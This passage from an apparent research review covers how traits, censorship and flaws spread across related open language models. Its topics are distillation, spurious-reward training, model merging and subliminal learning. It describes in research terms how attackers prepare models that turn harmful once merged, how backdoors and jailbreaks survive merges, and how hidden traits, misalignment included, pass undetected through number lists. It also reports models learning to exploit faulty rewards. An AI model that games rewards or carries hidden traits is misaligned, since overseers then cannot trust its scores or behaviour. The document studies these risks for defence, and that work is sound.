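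R1's skill passed to both the Qwen and Llama models distilled from it, but its political censorship seems to have passed on much less. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) note in *R1dacted* that, by DeepSeek's results, the distilled models perform about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and coding. They also collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China, all of which R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement praising Chinese policy. The distilled Qwen models censored between 0.26 and 0.30 per cent of the same prompts, and the Llama models 0.25 and 0.15 per cent.

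DeepSeek-V3, the general assistant that DeepSeek built on the same base as R1, censored 13.4 per cent. That is much less than R1 did, so most of R1's tendency to censor must have come from post-training.

The most likely reason that the distilled models escaped R1's censorship is that their training examples included few of its censored answers. Naseh and colleagues tested how many such answers it would take to pass the censorship on. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the model censored its responses to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the figure was 95.5 per cent. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. A few dozen examples can therefore determine whether a distilled model picks up its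 teacher's disposition, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal it.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for the distilled Llama with 70 billion weights. The researchers had the model list subjects it avoids, then tested each subject with six requests and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half. The distilled model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, among others, while the Llama model it was made from refused none of these.

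The two results may differ partly because a search for the subjects a model handles worst will find refusals that are rare in a broad sample. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Taiwan is one of the most common subjects in Naseh and colleagues' prompts. The wording may also matter, because about 90 per cent of those prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager and colleagues had the model write its own requests. If Rager and colleagues' result is more typical, R1 gave a Llama derivative a political disposition that its base did not have. Neither study compared the models' factual errors, which the base probably influences most.

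### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, post-trained R1 to remove its censorship and released the result as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered the censorship. Perplexity did not disclose where the replacement answers came from. Its model description, *R1 1776*, reports tests on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reasoning scores similar to R1's.

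R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts, so by Naseh and colleagues' measure the repair worked completely. But it may have reduced accuracy. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and asked two OpenAI models which model's answer was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose R1's in 58 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The judges only compared pairs of answers, so the figures don't show how many errors either model made. Still, Perplexity seems to have removed a flaw shared by every copy of R1 and introduced some new ones specific to R1 1776.

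Perplexity also made a version with 70 billion weights from the distilled Llama. Rager and colleagues found that it refused none of the sensitive subjects at full precision, but refused ten groups of them when its weights were compressed to 8-bit numbers. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was serving the compressed one to customers, and corrected this by 8 April 2025.

The fine-tuning had evidently left enough of the disposition in the weights for a small disturbance to bring it back. This case fits the view in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which describes R1's censorship as neither a mask that comes off cleanly nor a fixed essence. The case also weakens the assumption that a compressed copy behaves like its original. Hugging Face lists twelve compressed versions of the full-size R1 1776, and someone who downloads one cannot rely on tests of the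 uncompressed model.

### What the reproductions repeated

DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or training code, so other groups set out to reconstruct them. Hugging Face began its Open-R1 project within days of the release. It published code and a large collection of R1's reasoning, then used them to fine-tune a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's mathematics models. This reproduced DeepSeek's distillation with open data. Repeating R1's full training would have required reinforcement learning on a model almost a hundred times as large.

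Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, repeated the R1-Zero experiment on Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion weights. It rewarded only correct answers, used an older algorithm than GRPO, and left out the later stages DeepSeek had used to turn its experiment into a usable assistant. TinyZero, a small project at Berkeley, spent less than $30 teaching a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to solve a number puzzle.

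DeepScaleR, from another Berkeley group, applied GRPO to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had already trained that Qwen model on R1's outputs, so DeepScaleR's model drew on both Qwen and DeepSeek.

All four projects made the method easier to study and cheaper to use, and all four produced Qwen derivatives. Open-R1 and DeepScaleR may have copied some of R1's mistakes along with its reasoning, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero used no answers from R1, so its models are more likely to share mistakes with other Qwen derivatives. One exception to the concentration on Qwen was SimpleRL-Zoo, which tried similar training on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral models.

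R1 may have done more for variety by changing what other companies released. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and Baidu and Moonshot both moved from mostly closed models towards open ones. Moonshot's open releases included Kimi K2. Both companies could already pretrain models, so R1 probably affected their willingness to publish weights more than their ability to train models. Their published weights still give developers more models to build on. Other developers built on DeepSeek's weights instead, as the American company Deep Cogito did when it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to make Cogito v2.1.

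### Random rewards

The recipe does not work the same way on every base model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems, varying only the reward, and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at about 49 per cent, improved with every reward they tried.

| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score, in percentage points |
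|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50 per cent chance of a reward | +21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is good, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama and OLMo models, spurious rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. Shao and colleagues also repeated two recently published methods, one of which trained on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

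Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code even before this training, though it could not run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90 per cent of answers.

This shift cannot explain the whole gain. If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9 per cent, a rise of less than 12 points. The other 9 or more points must have come from answers becoming more accurate within each kind.

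### Competing explanations

With random rewards, GRPO's scores average out to zero for every answer, so one would expect training to change little. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's limit on how far each round can move a token's probability. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, then once a token's probability has risen by more than a fifth, GRPO discards further increases but still applies decreases. Once the probability has fallen by more than a fifth, it does the reverse.

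In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit has an effect and the probability tends to rise. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence. DeepSeek reports that R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used a far looser limit, which let a probability grow elevenfold, so this effect should hardly have arisen there.

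Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report results that support this account. When they trained the same Qwen model with two algorithms that lack such limits, random rewards did not change its performance.

Wu and colleagues think that, in this case, the model is confidently reciting memorised text. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Neither model completed any of the problems published after the Qwen model. The test problems had almost certainly been in Qwen's pretraining text, so random rewards could raise its score by making memorised answers more likely.

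To check this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Shao and colleagues' own results are similar. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, but on the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, the spurious and weak rewards changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

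But long arithmetic is unlike competition mathematics, so the gain may have vanished partly because the task was different. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, if the model is strong enough that most of the randomly rewarded answers are good. They also point out that none of their training problems appear in the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers only part of the objection, because Wu and colleagues found the leak in the test problems.

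Some of the gain may not come from learning. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group found that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 per cent with no training. Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's standard chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement disappears when that model is tested without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official figures to check whether they were too low, and *Spurious Rewards* was their first case.

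*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes the cause as still undecided because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. All the explanations attribute it to something specific to the starting model, whether memorised problems, a habit of writing code or general strength. An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the starting model's influence unusually well. It compared two versions of one OLMo 2 model, the first from the end of its main pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens and the second from 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to more selective data. Both were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but they responded differently, even though the second had seen only about 0.1 per cent more pretraining text.

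### Many studies on one base

Shao and colleagues cite ten papers on this kind of training that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Because the papers relied on the same base model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In an invented example, a useless training method has a 20 per cent chance of seeming to work on any given base because of some quirk of that base. If ten groups test the method on the same base, there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten are fooled, compared with 0.8 per cent for three groups using three bases with unrelated quirks.

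The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. The control is useful even to a group that can test only one base model, because it shows how much of a gain would have appeared without a real reward signal.

Safety research that uses this recipe has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to exploit faulty rewards even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A team that worked only with Llama could conclude that a faulty reward was harmless, and the much larger number of models that people build on Qwen could then learn to cheat from the same reward.

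## Merged models

A merged model can have several parents, unlike a fine-tuned model, which has one. Merging combines the weights of existing models by arithmetic, usually with no further training, so it takes very little compute. In Laufer and colleagues' maps of open models, merges turn family trees into networks. Merges are also common. Cebrian counted about half as many recorded links from text generators to merged models as to fine-tuned ones, although each merge adds one link per parent.

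People usually merge models to get several models' skills in one. Whether this makes the population more varied depends on the arithmetic they use.

### Averaging fine-tunes of one base

The simplest merge takes two models fine-tuned from the same base and averages them weight by weight. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.502 in one model and to 0.499 in the other, the merged model gets 0.5005.

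Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, showed that an average of models can outperform each of them. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, the best single model scored 80.38 per cent and the average of all 72 scored 79.97. The researchers then went through the models from best to worst, keeping each one in the average only if accuracy on a separate set of images did not fall. The average of the five models kept this way scored 81.03 per cent. On five harder image collections, the score rose from 47.83 to 50.75. Gains on text classification were smaller, between 0 and 1.4 points.

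The older alternative is an ensemble, which runs every model and averages their outputs. An ensemble of the CLIP models scored 81.19 per cent, but running 72 models takes 72 times as much compute as running one. Wortsman and colleagues also found that ensembling, unlike weight averaging, makes a model's confidence match its accuracy better. Ensembles also help with oversight, because differences between the models' outputs are a useful sign that an answer is doubtful, and merging the models removes that sign.

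Developers also merge their own models before release, which improves a lineage without adding a new one. Averaging weights from successive points in one training run is an old technique, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer work that applies it during pretraining. When Meta post-trained Llama 3, it averaged models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings.

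### Adding the differences

Task arithmetic, a method from 2022, works with each model's difference from the base. For two fine-tuned models A and B, the merged weights are

base + a(A − base) + b(B − base)

where a and b set how much of each difference to add. If both are ½, the result is the plain average. If both are 1, the merged model gets everything that both rounds of fine-tuning changed. A negative number subtracts what a model learned, although the survey warns that this often makes the text less fluent.

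Surprisingly, adding up changes to billions of weights can produce a working model. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, which studied models that handle images and text, attributes this to a property that arises during pretraining. Moving the weights in different directions affects the model's behaviour on different sets of inputs, so changes for different tasks mostly don't interfere with each other.

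Merged models sometimes have conflicting changes to the same weight. For example, if three models change a weight by +0.0020, +0.0010 and −0.0015, the average is only +0.0005, so most of the first model's change is lost. TIES, a merging method from 2023, first discards the smallest changes in each model, on the assumption that they matter least. For each remaining weight, it then chooses the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example, the direction is positive and the result is +0.0015.

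DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, reduces collisions by deleting most of the changes at random. If two models each lose 90 per cent of their changes, only 1 per cent of the weights still have changes from both. To compensate for the deletions, DARE multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), where p is the proportion deleted. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 has a 90 per cent chance of becoming zero and a 10 per cent chance of becoming 0.01, so its expected value is still 0.001. Each unit in the network adds up many inputs, so the random errors tend to cancel.

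Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90 per cent, and sometimes 99 per cent, of the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with little effect on performance. These changes were small, usually within 0.002. But deleting just 10 per cent of the fine-tuned weights entirely, including the values inherited from the base model, brought performance close to zero. Deleting changes also stopped working on models that had undergone further pretraining, where the changes reached about 0.03. The method might therefore fail on a model like Composer, which Cursor pretrained further before fine-tuning it.

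These refinements matter less than their number suggests, since Yu and colleagues report that plain averaging already gives satisfactory results for models that generate text. Researchers have still developed newer methods to reduce collisions. In *Resolving Interference (RI)*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues measure how far the merged model's internal activity drifts from its parents' and adapt the models to reduce the drift.

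### Why merging usually needs a common ancestor

Wortsman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two image classifiers from the same random starting weights, with the same settings, but showed them the training images in different orders. Averaging the two models' weights produced a model that did no better than random guessing. When the two models shared the first part of their training before separating, averaging them did not reduce accuracy.

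One way to measure the problem is to move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and test the models along the way. The loss barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two ends. Models fine-tuned from one base usually have little or no barrier between them, because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from a shared starting point. Fine-tuning with very large steps can still create a barrier.

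A more basic problem with separately trained models is that their units are in different orders. Suppose that in one small network the first unit responds to plurals and the second to questions, and in another the order is reversed. The networks behave identically, but averaging them gives two units that each respond weakly to both.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to solve this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. They could not try every order because ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55,109 equivalent ones. Instead, they matched units by comparing their responses to the same inputs, by comparing their weights, or by searching for the best order with a training procedure. Comparing weights took seconds to minutes and did almost as well as the training procedure, which took far more computation.

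Reordering removed the barrier between two separately trained networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it only lowered the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would help. They also built an artificial pair of networks that no reordering could connect, so success depends on how the networks were trained.

### Merging across lineages in 2026

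Reordering is not enough to merge language models from different companies, because they often have different numbers of layers and units and different tokenizers. Researchers have recently found partial workarounds.

*Transport and Merge* (2026) matches units across differently built models by comparing their activity on a small set of inputs, then uses the matches to transfer weights, with the aim of helping models for languages with little training text learn from larger models. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) transfers knowledge between Llama, Qwen and Mistral models through their adapters. The receiving model stays largely intact, but the method learns the transfer from a small set of examples, so it is closer to light training than to plain arithmetic. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) combines models of very different sizes without training or matching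 units. Simple averaging works surprisingly well in some conditions and fails in others.

If these methods become as easy to use as ordinary merging, they could make model lineages less independent. A developer might choose a Qwen model to monitor a Llama model because the two were pretrained separately. That reason would be weaker if the Qwen model had received weights from Llama. The merged model might be an unusual combination, but it could share flaws with both families.

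### Sakana's search and the leaderboard merges

Someone who merges models has to decide how much of each parent model to use. In 2024 Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated this choice with an evolutionary search. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how the search works. It starts with a batch of random settings and builds a merged model from each. It tests these models on a chosen task, picks the best, and draws the next batch of settings close to that model's. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. Merging and testing a candidate takes much less computation than a training run.

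Sakana's best-known merge combined a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. It solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of its parents. This is the strongest kind of case for merging as a source of variety, since no single parent had both skills to the same degree. The result is still a Mistral derivative, though, and if all three parents inherited a mistake from Mistral, the search for the best merge had no correct version to select.

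A similar selection happened publicly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open models by their scores on a fixed set of tests. Yu and colleagues used DARE to make a merge that ranked first among models with 7 billion weights. By early 2024, that part of the ranking held many merges by hobbyists. A typical merge recipe is about twenty lines long. In *TIES-Merging*, the Hugging Face user Cartinoe5930 combined four models from the Mistral family, including one for mathematics. The user set the software to keep half of each model's changes and weight the models equally.

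Merging makes benchmark rankings less reliable. It takes little compute, so a developer can make many merges and will probably publish the one with the highest score. If 100 merges are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points above their true level. A merge can also score well because one of its parents was trained on the test questions. Other people then use the top-ranked models as parents, so both chance and leaked test questions affect which weights spread.

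### What merging does to variety

Suppose k builders fine-tune the same base, and each changes a given weight by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of s². The sum of their changes has a variance of ks². Averaging the models divides that sum by k, and therefore its variance by k², which leaves

s² / k.

Averaging four builders' models typically halves the changes each builder made to the base, but changes that all four made in the same direction remain at full size. The average therefore keeps the base and what the builders had in common, and shrinks what was particular to each. The common part may be large, judging by how similarly sibling models' descriptions change.

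*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives some idea of how a model's behaviour changes as it moves closer to its base. It merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own bases in different proportions. As the base's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell, then levelled off at about the base's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen.

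The paper argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't guarantee how the merge will behave, because a model with weights halfway between those of two others need not behave halfway between them. Matching the base model's safety is also of little help to someone who chose the instruction-tuned model for how it treats users.

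Summing the changes, by contrast, moves the merged model farther from the base. If k independent changes each have variance s², their sum has variance ks², so a sum of four is typically twice as far from the base as each parent is. Summing can produce combinations of skills that no parent had, but it also adds each parent's flaws at full strength.

Many merges can be made from a few parents, and they add less variety than their number suggests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every possible pair from five specialised models related to Llama 2, which gave ten merges. If the five models' changes are independent and each merge is a plain average, two merges that share a parent have a correlation of 0.5 in their changes, and two that share none have a correlation of zero. Each merge shares a parent with six of the other nine, so the average correlation is one third. By Clemen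 and Winkler's formula, the effective number is

10 / (1 + 9 × ⅓) = 2.5.

The ten merges each average two of the same five parents, so together they are equivalent to only 2.5 independent merges. Averaging all ten adds nothing beyond averaging the original five models. If people merge the merges, the number of models keeps growing without any new training. This calculation covers only the changes made after pretraining, and all ten merges also share their base. It also applies only to weights, and two merges with correlated weights could still fail on different questions.

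### One unsafe parent

Hammoud and colleagues tested merges in which one parent was less safe than the others. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and used another model to judge what share of the answers were safe. They then made merges with TIES and Sakana's evolutionary search. They ran two versions of the search, one designed only to preserve expertise, such as medical knowledge, and one that also used harmful questions paired with refusals.

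| Parents | Parents' safety scores (%) | Merge chosen for expertise | Merge chosen for expertise and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

Choosing for expertise alone produced a merge whose safety fell between that of its parents in the first case, but below that of its least safe parent in the other two. The arithmetic of merging may explain this. The base models were versions of Mistral or Llama 3 that already had safety training. The difference between an expert and such a base includes the removal of that training, so adding a fraction *a* of the difference leaves only 1 − *a* of the training in place. If the search adds 0.7 of the difference from each of two experts, what remains is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the merge has in effect subtracted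 the safety training.

Results with another method, LM-Cocktail, partly fit this explanation. LM-Cocktail takes a weighted average of the parent models, so it can dilute safety training but never subtract it. Without safety data, its merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 72.5, between the two parents' scores, but its three-model merge scored 62.3, slightly below the worst parent's score.

Including safety data in the search did not reduce expertise. The merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM got 73.6 per cent of medical and biological questions right with safety data and 73.2 per cent without it. A merge found by trying many settings by hand scored higher than both on those questions, with 74.1 per cent, and scored 89.3 per cent on safety. So a merge with an unsafe parent can still be safe if someone checks for safety when choosing the settings.

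### Checking and repairing merges

Hammoud and colleagues' method needs at least one parent that already refuses harmful requests. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mix the changes that made one model an expert in some field with the changes that made another model safe. They report safer experts that keep their usefulness. The survey describes a more selective approach called SafeMERGE, which merges only some layers of a fine-tuned model to restore the safety it has lost.

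All these defences work only on flaws the builder knows about. A builder can collect examples of refusals of harmful requests, but has no examples of a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. If only one parent model has the backdoor, averaging may weaken it, while adding that parent's changes in full is more likely to preserve it.

Anyone who relies on a merged model has to test it as a new model, because testing its parents is not enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows, in experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, that an attacker can prepare models that refuse harmful requests on their own but comply once merged. Merging can also introduce faults without an attacker. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* found that merged models sometimes produce stretches of degenerate text even when their overall scores improve.

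Merging cannot remove a flaw that all the parents inherited unchanged from their base, whatever the settings, because none of the parents differ from the base in the weights that cause the flaw. The ten Llama 2 merges in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* refused nearly all plainly stated harmful requests, as their parents did, but remained vulnerable to attacks developed against their shared base.

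## Experiments on traits passed between related models

Models with a common base share its flaws, and they may also pass new ones to each other unusually easily. A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire a preference that is never mentioned in those outputs, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. This happens most readily when both models started from the same weights.

Anyone with the training examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models could have searched them for censored answers, but examples that pass on a trait through subliminal learning contain nothing so obvious to search for.

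### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats, and have it continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

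A control student learns from lists written by a model with no such instruction, so the numbers must contain some information about cats. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written-out reasoning as training data, and misalignment as the trait.

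The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals. They also tried to detect the trait in the data, for instance by asking other models to judge the lists. None of these methods worked, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from unrelated models. If that held generally, a separate pretraining run would protect a model completely from this kind of influence.

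### Why a shared starting point should matter

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and let d be the small change to the weights that gives the teacher its preference. On any input, including a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by approximately Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to match the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply each weight's movement by the corresponding part of d and add up the results. The total is

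dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never takes it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

For example, a model might have two weights and output the first minus the second. Giving the teacher the preference raised its first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.4, so its output fell by 0.1. To match that output, the student lowers its first weight by 0.05 and raises its second by 0.05. The student's first weight has moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but multiplying the two models' changes for each weight and adding the results gives (−0.05 × 0.3) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.005. This is positive, so overall the student has moved slightly towards the teacher.

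The argument doesn't apply if the student began from different random numbers. Most of the gap between the two models is then unrelated to the preference, and the student's units are in a different order, so the same change to the same weights would have a different effect. But this doesn't rule out transfer, because the argument is only that a shared start is enough for a first step in the teacher's direction.

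It also covers only a very small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that a full training run keeps moving towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the student correctly identified an average of 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

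The student's steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78 per cent of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that tendency from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the three outputs just as well. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a fuller mathematical account of the same experiment and conclude that a shared start is strictly necessary there.

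To find the source of the signal in language models, Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. If the signal came from learned associations, such as a model that loves cats writing more nines because people say cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer by blurring what the model had learned. The result suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental quirks of the weights, which a separately pretrained model would be unlikely to share.

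### Separating the kinds of relatedness

Two language models from different companies differ in their random starting weights (initialisation), training text, the order of that text, size and architecture. If a trait fails to pass between them, researchers can't tell which difference was responsible. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied these properties more systematically, using two collections of small models that researchers had pretrained for controlled comparisons.

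One collection came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the pretraining of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, nine times each, changing the initialisation and the order of the data. The other came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained 1,050 OLMo models with up to a billion weights on 25 bodies of text.

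Three Pythia models were labelled as sharing the original model's data order but having their own initialisations. Tang and colleagues found that, after the first recorded training step, the weights of all three matched the original's exactly, as if something had reset them. The researchers therefore pretrained two replacements. Anyone who had relied on the labels would have mistaken closely related models for independent ones.

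For most of their tests, Tang and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 statements of preference for one animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of these continuations. They measured the probability that a student would complete sentences such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the" with that animal. The gain is this probability minus the same probability for a control student, trained in the same way on numbers from the unmodified model.

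Transfer depends heavily on training settings, so Tang and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of settings for each pair of models. An average over all of them could hide an effect that appears only with some settings. They therefore counted exceedances, which are runs where the student gives the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same animal and pair of models.

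The table's medians include only exceedances, so they don't describe a typical run. The tests across sizes and architectures used only the dog trait, which passed between models more strongly than the other animal traits, so the last two columns give a fairer comparison.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances, share of runs | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Exceedances, dogs only | Median gain, dogs only |
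|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 96% | 49.0 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 54% | 10.4 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 28% | 3.3 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 14% | 5.6 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed between models in every row of the table, so none of the shared properties is necessary for this to happen. When initialisation and data order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 runs were exceedances. To estimate how many would occur by chance, Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times, and 95 per cent of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer exceedances.

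Most runs between separately initialised models still failed to beat every control, and the successful ones usually had small gains. Even a gain of 0.8 points is notable, because the untrained models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. The largest gain without a shared initialisation or data order was 61.1 points. Separate pretraining made strong transfer rare, at least among these models, but did not rule it out.

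A shared initialisation helped more than a shared data order. For dogs, the average gain across all runs was 6.8 points higher when models shared only their initialisation than when they shared neither. Sharing only the data order gave no clear advantage over sharing neither.

These figures probably overstate what would happen in practice. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, but transfer was detectable after much shorter training.

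### OLMo and the repeated training run

The OLMo results agree only in part. With elephants as the preferred animal, Tang and colleagues found exceedances in 86 per cent of runs within the same model, with a median gain of 9.6 points. When the models had different training text, a shared initialisation gave no detectable advantage. Exceedances occurred in 37 per cent of runs with or without one, and the median gains were 2.1 points with a shared initialisation and 2.5 without.

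The Pythia models with a shared initialisation were trained on the same text in a different order, while the OLMo models with a shared initialisation were trained on different text. Training on different text may make two models different enough to cancel the benefit of a shared initialisation, though the difference between the families could have other causes. OLMo models that shared their text but not their initialisation had more exceedances (48 per cent), but their average gain was not significantly higher than that of the other mismatched pairs.

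Tang and colleagues also repeated the original Pythia pretraining with the same initialisation, data order and software version, but on eight processors instead of 32, which changes the rounding of numbers during training. The repeat and the original passed preferences to each other only about as well as models with the same initialisation and a different data order. For passing on preferences, a published recipe is therefore a poor substitute for the weights, because someone who follows it exactly may still get a model that is less closely related to the original than a copy would be.

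### What carries the preference

To see how much information the student needs, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones. They drew every number independently, using only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, these lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer within a model. In OLMo they preserved only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more there. A filter that hid one kind of signal could miss the other.

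A model's ability to pass on a preference also differs from its ability to acquire one. Tang and colleagues tested versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining, and some were better teachers than students. Reversing the roles of two models could therefore change the result a great deal.

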